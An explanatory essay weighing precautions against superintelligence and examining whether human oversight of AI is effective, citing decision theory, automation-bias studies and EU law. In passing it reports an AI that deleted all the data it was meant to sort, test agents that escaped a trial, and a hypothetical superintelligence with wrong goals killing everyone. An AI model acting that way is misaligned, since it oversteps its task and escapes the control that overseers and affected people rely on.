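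Amodei is persuasive about experiments that need a capable model. But the 2023 letter also called for companies and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules that independent experts would enforce. That work depends much less on how capable the models are. If governments had started on it in 2023, they might have had trained inspectors by 2026, when Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company. They could also have done it without a pause, so this reply supports early preparation more than it supports stopping AI in 2023.

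The other half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is harder to change once it is established, also counts against waiting. Gans points to nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactors and made it harder to switch to designs that might have been safer. He worries that AI companies could similarly commit to one approach before its harms appear. Governments could fund research on alternatives now, without knowing which approach will turn out to be dangerous, so that switching would be possible later.

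### Which precautions depend on the date

A precaution is worth taking now, however distant superintelligence is, if it requires few resources, helps with today's AI, or takes so long that a late start would defeat its purpose. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) suggest two such precautions in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. One is basic research on control methods that would still work as AI becomes more capable. The other is for governments to practice solving existing international problems so that they have experience when they face harder ones. Both would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived.

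The burden of other precautions grows with every year they last. Suppose governments halted large training runs for five years, starting now. If the median arrival date is 24 years away, there is a 13% chance that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived during the halt. If the median is four years away, the chance is 58%. In the 24-year case, the halt would still delay superintelligence, but researchers would spend those five years studying models from which they might learn little about the dangerous ones.

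| Precaution | If superintelligence is decades away | If it is a few years away |
|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling AI | Worth doing, since results may take decades | Worth doing, especially on current models |
| Incident reporting and outside evaluators | Worth doing for today's AI | Urgent |
| More secure software | Worth doing, since criminals attack it already | Urgent |
| Tools for tracking AI chips and verifying a treaty | Worth starting, because they take years | Useful only if governments can speed them up |
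| A compulsory wait before AI helps to build its successor | Slows useful research for little gain | Buys time to study a dangerous model |
| A halt to large training runs | Costs years of benefits and teaches little | Possibly the only measure that works in time |

Preparing to halt AI development is worthwhile no matter when superintelligence is expected, but whether the halt itself is worthwhile depends on the date. A government that expects superintelligence in 2050 can reasonably refuse to stop training runs in 2026. It has much less reason to refuse to train inspectors, who could check the safety of today's AI in the meantime and would already be in place if the forecast proved wrong.

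## Whether the precautionary principle works when both choices are dangerous

Precaution is easy to justify when it endangers nobody, as with training inspectors, but a decades-long halt is harder to justify because the delay could also lead to deaths.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Maximin, which judges each option by its worst outcome, is the most common way to make precaution precise. It needs no probabilities, only a ranking of the outcomes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated it in 2006 with two options. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A bullet is worse than a slap, so someone who follows maximin chooses B.

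Probabilities could change that, as Sunstein points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). If option A paid the $100 all but one time in ten million, and option B nearly always brought the slap, A might be the better choice. Maximin can also seem too cautious when little is at stake. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option is worth 7 or 6 and the other 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

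Gardiner therefore defended maximin only under certain conditions. He took three from John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice, and added the last one himself:

- Nobody can give the outcomes reliable probabilities.
- The people choosing care little for what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject have outcomes they could not accept.
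- The threat is realistic.

His everyday example was a family that insures its house, paying a premium it will hardly miss to rule out a loss it could not bear.

### Does superintelligence meet the conditions?

Human extinction is clearly unacceptable, but whether it is a realistic outcome is more controversial. In *The Black Hole Challenge* (2019), the Swedish philosopher Christian Munthe compares urgent warnings about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. Bengio replies in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that the chance of extinction is not slight. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put it at 5%.

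The law professor Matthew Tokson adds some precedents in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). Some AI systems have pursued goals their developers never intended, including one that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted all of it. More capable species have also driven less capable ones extinct. These precedents are enough to make the threat realistic, though they don't show that superintelligence would kill everyone.

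There are no reliable probabilities for catastrophic harm from AI. Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. The economist Milton Friedman rejected the idea of unknowable odds, arguing that people act as if they gave every event a probability. Sunstein answers that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but that this doesn't mean the dogs never face real uncertainty.

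But Sunstein thinks complete ignorance of the odds is rare. Experts can often give a range, and a range may be enough. If the chance of extinction is between 5% and 20%, the expected deaths are between 400 million and 1.6 billion. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would then support strong precautions without maximin.

This creates a difficulty for Tokson, who calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants maximin. He also argues that experts can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the chances of each step toward it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence, a 40% chance that it then has the wrong goals, and a 25% chance that it then kills everyone. The estimated risk of extinction is 5%. Maximin ignores probabilities, so the more people can trust such an estimate, the less reason they have to use maximin.

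The condition that people care little for the gains is the hardest to meet. Bostrom's surgery patient, who will die without the operation, cares about the gain more than anything else. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. That seems right for a large chance of extinction, but not for every chance. Häggström observes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that even crossing a street has a minuscule chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. People cross streets anyway, so they evidently accept some chance of the worst outcome, and they need at least a rough idea of how large that chance is.

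A precaution meets the condition more easily if it only postpones the gains. Bengio argues that it may be worth finding a cure for cancer a bit later to control the risks first. A two-year delay for safety tests would do little harm to most people, though someone who has cancer now could die waiting. A permanent ban would give up the gains altogether, so it fails the condition unless narrower AI could supply most of them.

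### Sunstein's alternatives to maximin

Sunstein had earlier proposed two narrower principles. Under his irreversible-harm principle, a government should pay extra to avoid harm it could not undo, because keeping a choice open has option value. Under his catastrophic-harm principle, it should give catastrophes their full weight even when they are improbable. He wrote several versions of the second principle, as the law professor Daniel Farber notes in *Uncertainty* (2012), and the strictest come close to maximin. A government also has to apply both principles to its precautions, which can themselves do irreversible or catastrophic harm.

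In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein concludes that maximin is usually a bad rule for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being. One reason is that it ignores lost benefits. A regulator following maximin would ban a new technology that could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Sunstein also warns about "miracles", extraordinary gains with a low or unknown probability, which he treats as the mirror image of worst cases.

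Another problem is that a country faces many dangers at once. It might spend everything it has on preventing one catastrophe of unknown probability, and have nothing left for an epidemic that is 90% likely and would kill a million people.

When he can, Sunstein uses break-even analysis instead. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, since even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This doesn't work when the possible harm ranges from nothing to human extinction.

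A related calculation is still useful because it shows how much a precaution would have to achieve. Suppose the United States spent $300 billion on AI safety. At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the program would pay for itself if it cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 11,000. People who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 20% might still agree on whether the program would achieve that reduction.

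Tokson's case for maximin is stronger for the kind of law he had in mind. He supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models. The governor vetoed it that same month. Such requirements give up only a small part of AI's benefits, so they come much closer to meeting Gardiner's conditions than a ban does. Tokson also concedes that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits it blocked would probably outweigh the harms, an exception that strict maximin would not allow.

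Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He and Tokson disagree less about what governments should do than about whether to call it maximin.

### When both choices can end in catastrophe

The table uses Bostrom's illustrative figures for how many more years the average person now alive would live.

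| | Superintelligence would be safe | Superintelligence would kill everyone | Superintelligence would be safe, and without it a pandemic would kill everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 1,400 years | 0 years | 1,400 years |
| Do not build | 40 years | 40 years | 0 years |

If only the first two situations are possible, maximin favors not building, because the worst result of building is 0 years and the worst result of not building is 40. If the pandemic is also possible, the worst result of either choice is 0 years, so maximin doesn't favor either. Sunstein suggests that when two options have similar worst cases, people should choose the one with the much better best case, which here would mean building.

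The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes this kind of argument, according to Häggström. Even if humanity never builds advanced AI, it could go extinct for other reasons, and AI might save it. Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance that AI causes extinction. Supporters of a ban can reply that narrower AI might prevent the pandemic, that superintelligence might help someone start one, and that a pandemic is much less likely than a rogue superintelligence to kill everyone. The last reply may well be correct, but it depends on probabilities, which maximin leaves out.

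Maximin also depends too much on small details of the worst case. If the pandemic spared one person in a hundred, the average would be 0.4 years instead of 0. The rule would again favor not building, even if the pandemic were almost certain and a disaster from superintelligence almost impossible.

Minimax regret is another rule that needs no probabilities. It picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what people got and the best they could have had. Without the pandemic, people would lose 40 years each if they built an unsafe superintelligence and miss out on 1,360 years each if they refused to build a safe one, so this rule favors building. Some economists prefer it to maximin because it counts lost benefits, while the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. The answer would change again if extinction also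 counted as the loss of all future generations.

### The α-precautionary principle

Farber proposes a compromise for cases in which nobody knows the odds. His α-precautionary principle gives each option a score that combines its best and worst cases:

α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

The number α (alpha) measures pessimism on a scale from 0, where only the best case counts, to 1, where only the worst case counts and the rule becomes maximin.

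Farber applied the rule to climate change. Suppose doing nothing could cost $1,000 trillion at worst and bring a gain of $1 trillion at best. Even an extreme optimist with an α of 0.01 would put the cost of doing nothing at about $9 trillion (0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1) and should be willing to spend a lot to avoid it. Farber was less cautious about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small particles, because it might bring extraordinary benefits. He would let research continue, study the health risks and restrict uses that exposed the public until more was known.

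Superintelligence has a worst case like climate change's and a best case that may exceed nanotechnology's. The next table gives the scores in years of life and omits the pandemic. One column uses Bostrom's 1,400 years for a success, and the other assumes a success would raise the average only to 60 years.

| α | Build, if success means 1,400 years | Build, if success means 60 years | Do not build |
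|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,260 | 54 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 700 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 140 | 6 | 40 |
| 0.98 | 28 | 1.2 | 40 |

With 1,400 years at stake, only someone with an α above about 0.97 should refuse to build, while with 60 years at stake, anyone with an α above one third should refuse. These thresholds equal the highest acceptable risks of extinction in Bostrom's model, because α replaces the probability in his formula. People who will not estimate the chance of disaster therefore still have to choose a number to use in its place.

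Farber considers it an advantage that politicians would have to state openly the best and worst cases they took seriously and how pessimistic they were (α), which voters can understand without knowing any statistics. He suggests that a central office could set standard values of α so that agencies didn't each choose their own. But the rule doesn't determine the right value, so someone who already wants a ban can choose 0.98 and someone who wants to build can choose 0.5.

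### The problem of scope

A precautionary principle usually applies once the chance of serious harm passes some threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 1% chance of extinction and each new AI model adds 0.1%. No single release reaches the threshold, but 50 releases together carry almost a 5% chance, so the principle would permit each release but rule out the whole series. In a commentary on AI and human survival, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that the principle does not specify whether to assess each release or the whole series.

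Vredenburgh takes the problem from Johanna Thoma's *Time for caution* (2022). Thoma argues that precaution has to guide a series of choices over time, and that people will often fail to follow it. The threshold is vague, so no single release seems to cross it. People also tend to ignore past risks that did no harm. After nine safe releases, a developer may think of the tenth as adding a 0.1% risk and forget the 0.9% that everyone has already faced.

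Häggström has a similar worry about Aaronson's 2%. If companies accepted that risk for every new model, extinction would become more likely than not after 35 releases. This assumes that the risk from each release is independent. If the outcomes all depend on the same unknown, such as whether current alignment methods work, early successes are some evidence about later models and the total risk is lower.

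Ignoring small risks is also hard to avoid. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out that defenders who allow any trade-off between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits need some threshold below which they ignore differences in risk. But these small differences add up.

A cumulative limit would stop small risks from adding up indefinitely. Governments could cap the total risk from all developers at 1%, so ten models at 0.1% each would use it up. But nobody can measure a 0.1% chance of extinction, and rival companies would fight over their shares. After ten safe models, developers would also press for a new allowance. If governments granted one every few years, the total risk would again have no limit.

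A limit on how capable AI may become, such as the one Altman and Brockman propose, is more practical. Developers can't avoid it by dividing their progress into small steps, because a hundred small improvements reach the same limit as one large improvement. But the limit works only to the extent that the measure of capability tracks the danger.

Such a limit would also miss dangers that come from how widely people use AI. Vredenburgh compares these to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, and the system seemed sound until it met a shock it could no longer absorb. Central banks now run stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with sudden losses. Vredenburgh wants similar tests of society's vulnerability to AI. For example, a regulator could check whether hospitals would keep working if the most popular AI model failed for a week.

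### Weighing two kinds of mistake

Kim Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, tries to reconcile precaution with the innovation principle. In its weak form, the innovation principle requires governments to consider how a new rule would affect innovation. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) treats the two as parts of one calculation, because a regulator can make two mistakes: blocking something harmless or allowing something harmful. Kaivanto compares their expected costs:

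ratio = (chance it is harmless × cost of blocking it) ÷ (chance it is harmful × cost of allowing it)

Suppose a new AI product has a 10% chance of being harmful. Allowing a harmful product would cause a loss of 100, while blocking a harmless one would cause a loss of 5. The ratio of the expected loss from blocking the product to the expected loss from allowing it is (0.9 × 5) ÷ (0.1 × 100), or 0.45. If the ratio is low enough, the regulator should stop the product at once, which Kaivanto calls a red light. If it is high enough, the product gets a green light. In between, the product gets an amber light, and the regulator waits and monitors, perhaps during a limited trial.

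The size of the amber zone depends on how well tests can tell harmful products from harmless ones. If they do no better than chance, there is no amber zone, and any ratio below 1 means stop. With the cutoff from Kaivanto's illustrations, the red light begins below a ratio of about 0.57 if tests are weak and harmful and harmless products score only 0.2 standard deviations apart. If the gap is one standard deviation, it begins below about 0.04. A regulator with weak tests should stop the product in the example, while one with better tests could allow a monitored trial.

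This may help explain why people disagree so sharply about AI. People who don't trust the tests have no middle option, so small differences in how they weigh the two mistakes lead some to demand a ban and others to demand no restrictions at all.

The calculation suits a program that recommends antibiotics, since a hospital can list what might go wrong. Kaivanto accepts that it doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list all their uses and the harm from each. People would also dispute the numbers. With superintelligence, a limited trial also might not stay limited, as OpenAI learned when its test agents escaped.

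### How high a price to pay

Munthe uses the term "price of precaution" for everything people give up to be careful, including money, delayed benefits and the risks of the precautions themselves. With most dangers, making a decision eventually matters more than learning more. Extinction seems to be an exception, because it is so much worse than other losses that one more study always looks worthwhile. Guarding against it could use up every resource people have. A government that gave everything to asteroid defense would have nothing left for superintelligence or clean drinking water.

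One solution Munthe considers is to look for an option that is good enough. Once people have one, riskier options and more demanding precautions both become much harder to justify. If everyone already lived to 300, hardly any risk would be worth taking to reach 400, whereas people who all died at 30 could reasonably risk more for extra years. Average life expectancy worldwide is now about 73, and people disagree about whether that is good enough. Bostrom's comparison with a dying patient assumes that it isn't. Someone content with an ordinary lifespan has reason to give up much more for safety.

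Munthe finds it slightly more promising to set end points and exit points in advance. People are reluctant to start an open-ended project, and once they start, they keep finding reasons to continue. A fixed limit helps with both problems, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. An arbitrary end date for a halt on superintelligence could be dangerous, because the halt might expire just before researchers found a serious flaw. It would be safer to require lawmakers, on that date, to publish what they had learned during the halt and vote on whether to extend it.

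### A version that compares both dangers

*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single decision rule can capture precaution. Maximin, at least, fails to capture it when both choices may end in catastrophe. A more modest principle, close to Sunstein's catastrophic-harm principle, still works: governments should take strong precautions against a realistic catastrophe if the precautions remove more catastrophic risk than they add, and the difference is large enough to justify the benefits people lose.

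Suppose superintelligence built today would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and each year without it carries a 0.1% chance of a pandemic that does the same. A ten-year delay adds about 1 percentage point of risk from a pandemic. If safety research during the delay lowers the risk from superintelligence to 5%, the total chance of extinction falls from 10% to about 6%. If research lowers it only to 9.5%, the delay raises the total to about 10.4%.

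This version of the precautionary principle requires rough probabilities, which maximin was meant to avoid. It also requires a limit that covers the whole series of models, a statement of how much to give up for precaution, and a date for reviewing that amount. It readily supports safety tests and outside evaluators, which add almost no catastrophic risk. It can support a halt of several years if researchers use the time well. Supporters of a permanent ban would also have to show that research is unlikely ever to make superintelligence safer than going without it.

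## Whether human oversight gives humans real control

Bans and safety tests determine which AI systems people may build or use. Once a hospital, court or army uses one, most laws rely on a human overseer who can reject its recommendations. This compromise appeals both to people who want humans to keep making the decisions and to people who want the benefits of AI. But it protects patients and defendants only if the overseer notices the AI's errors and has the time, skill and authority to correct them.

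### Why people miss a machine's errors

Automation bias leads overseers to check too little. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students fly a simulated plane. Some had a computer that usually warned them of problems, and the others had only the gauges. Students with the computer noticed 59% of the problems it missed, compared with 97% for students without it.

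Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had made some of these suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

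Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with a model's advice available. Half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the rest.

Attention also fades when there is little to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

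An overseer catches a smaller share of errors as the AI gets better. Suppose a hospital system makes 100 errors in 1,000 prescriptions and the doctors who check them miss 16%, so 16 errors reach patients. If a better system makes ten errors and the doctors miss 30%, three reach patients. Patients are safer with the better system, but the doctors now prevent seven errors instead of 84, and a rare disaster is more likely to get past them.

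### Losing the skill to step in

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a further problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories and power plants. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest. But operators who rarely do the job by hand get worse at it. Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

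In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots had little training in flying by hand at high altitude. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that began using AI to spot adenomas in late 2021. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, when they used AI for some examinations but not others, they found at least one in 22.4% of those done without it.

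The AI may not have caused all of that drop. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening program and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra work might explain the result. The doctors also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before. With the AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the AI was introduced. This could mean that the AI made up for only part of the skill they had lost, or that busier clinics and different patients had lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

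Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, hospitals might be able to restore the doctors' performance faster than they could rebuild a lost skill, but patients would still be worse off in the meantime.

Beginners may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library and let a randomly chosen half use AI. The AI group scored 50% on a test afterward, and the others scored 67%. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study, though it covers a single short task. A hospital that lets AI prescribe today will need doctors in twenty years who can tell when the AI is wrong, and some of those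 doctors are in medical school now.

### Too little time

Even a skilled and attentive overseer needs time to check. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses news reports about AI systems that the Israeli army used to choose bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources told the magazines +972 and Local Call that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person a system had marked, only to confirm that the target was male. At that pace an officer could approve 180 people as targets an hour. The system reportedly made mistakes in about 10% of cases, so about 18 of those approvals would be wrong. The army has disputed the reports and says its analysts examine targets independently.

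According to the same reports, superiors judged officers by how many targets they produced, so the army was partly responsible for the shortage of time. Civilian employers can also create such a shortage. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected with the help of a computer program. Cigna disputed the report.

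Leaders have little time to respond to a nuclear attack, because a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. AI could detect a launch faster and give them more time to think. But Amoroso and colleagues point out that a single false alarm could start a nuclear war, so somebody would have to verify each warning. That could use up all the time the AI had saved, especially if nobody could tell how the AI had reached its conclusion.

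### Blame without control

When oversight fails, the overseer often takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can likewise absorb the blame for an accident and protect the company that built the machine. Unlike a responsibility gap, a moral crumple zone leaves someone to blame, but that person is either not responsible or only one of several who are.

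In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them attentive. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had some control, because she could have watched the road, but Uber had assigned her to monitor an automated car, which people are known to do badly.

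Fear of blame can also make oversight worse. Amoroso and colleagues note that an officer who overrules an AI system will personally be blamed if the decision goes wrong, while one who follows the system can blame it instead. An officer who wants to protect his career will therefore overrule the system less often than he should. An army could reduce this pressure by reviewing an officer's mistakes as strictly when he followed the system as when he overruled it.

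### Whether people and AI do better together

Oversight may still be useful despite these problems, since a careless overseer might catch more errors than he adds. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone, but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever was better on its own.

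When people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One research team found both effects using the same experimental design.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
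| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it reject good advice and accept bad advice. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence level made no significant difference. People and AI together did better at open-ended work such as writing than at choosing from a list of options, which is the kind of task most overseers have.

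As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and requiring a person to approve its decisions on those tasks would lower average accuracy. This is a serious problem for laws that treat human approval as a safeguard. But average accuracy can obscure the rare disasters that overseers are there to prevent, and few of these experiments tested trained professionals like those who would oversee a hospital system for years.

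Newer studies with language models mostly fit the pattern. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors had a better answer available but often didn't use it. Careful design can improve the combination. In a 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, the doctor and the AI each gave an opinion, and the AI then summarized where they disagreed. These doctors scored 82 to 85%, compared with 75% for doctors using ordinary reference tools. The AI alone scored 90%, too close to the score of the doctors working with it for the trial to show a real difference.

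Members of the public do worse. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what to do. Language models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the full description. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, partly because they left out important details when they described the problem to the models. They did no better than people without the models. This matters for any plan to have patients oversee their own AI doctors.

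### The false alarm of 1983

Supporters of human oversight often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On September 26, 1983, he was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

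Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was also new and he didn't fully trust it, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had thought the odds were about even.

Petrov's story shows that a person can use knowledge that nobody built into the machine. It doesn't support the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war, because he had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported an attack, his commanders would still have had to decide how to respond, and within minutes radar would have failed to confirm the attack. American officers also rejected false alarms in 1979 and 1980 after checking them against other sensors. These cases are better evidence for independent sensors and several stages of review than for trusting one person.

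Petrov's one correct decision doesn't show how often people get such decisions right. He was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he thought that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack. The system was also new, which gave him good reason to distrust it. An officer whose AI had been right every night for ten years would find its warning much harder to ignore.

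### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and medical devices, but not military AI. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, overrule it and stop the system. When a system identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, at least two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

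Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July with an amending regulation (published on EUR-Lex).

| AI system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | From December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From August 2, 2028 |
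| Systems already in use on those dates | Only if the design changes significantly |
| Systems already in use that are meant for public authorities | By August 2, 2030 |

A hospital could therefore keep using an older AI system for choosing antibiotics without meeting Article 14, as long as the system wasn't meant for public authorities and its design stayed much the same.

The rules on awareness and double-checking may also accomplish less than lawmakers hope. In a 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a court could insist on evidence that overseers catch errors, but the article sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

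Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, there are exceptions when the person consents, a contract makes the automated decision necessary, or another law authorizes it. In these cases, people must have safeguards, which can include asking for a human to step in.

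The word "solely" weakens Article 22. If a bank clerk approves every rejection a computer proposes, the bank can argue that a human made the decision. Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* argues that Article 22 should also forbid such rubber-stamping. The EU's highest court went some way toward this in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It ruled that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily to decide whether to lend. Under Britain's version of the law, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated unless there was "meaningful human involvement", though Britain now permits most automated decisions with safeguards.

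The EU may still change Article 22. The European Commission proposed that the article no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposed this. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on October 21 but must still negotiate with the European Parliament, as The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports. The existing Article 22 stays in force until they agree.

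### Can oversight rules protect bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, technology policy scholar Ben Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies and found that they generally require overseers to do things that, according to the evidence, people cannot do reliably. The rules then make a flawed system look safe. A welfare office that could not defend its software can point out that a caseworker approves every decision, and the software company can blame the caseworker when a decision is wrong. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* similarly argues that companies can satisfy the GDPR by setting up a review department instead of asking whether they should use the system at all.

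Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision in question and to present evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the proposal through a democratic process, and the agency could use the algorithm only if the proposal was approved.

One reply is that removing human overseers can be worse than keeping imperfect ones. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare payments with averaged yearly income and demanded money back, with far less staff checking than before. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Caseworkers would have caught many of those errors if they had still been contacting employers. Green can accept this, since he doesn't want agencies to automate everything. He would have required the government to defend its calculation before it sent any demands.

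Another reply is that human review also lets people appeal decisions after they are made. A woman who has lost her housing benefit can tell an official about circumstances that the form left out. Appeals also make it somewhat easier for officials to stay attentive. If one decision in 100 is wrong but one appeal in four is justified, an official hearing appeals sees errors often and has a reason to look for them. But appeals don't help people who don't know that a machine made a mistake, and they come too late for a patient who has already died.

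Green's plan also has a weakness, because an agency could write its justifications as routinely as a tired caseworker approves decisions. The plan's most useful part is still its demand for evidence, which a regulator could add to Article 14 without waiting for a vote on every algorithm.

### Designs that might work better

Overseers could judge a case before they see the AI's answer, so that the answer can't influence them. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. People who decided first, or who had to wait or ask for the AI's suggestion, followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation right away. Participants also tended to like these designs less.

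People who decide first can become attached to their own answers. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who recorded an opinion before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether the AI was right or wrong. In Everett's trial, the order made no clear difference, with doctors scoring 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first. Deciding first therefore makes most sense when the overseer is at least as good as the AI and an independent opinion is worth the extra time.

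Planting test errors is one way to counter lost vigilance. Airport security software adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then reveals to the screener that they were fake. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets later. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 people ran a simulated industrial plant with help from an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not thoroughly enough.

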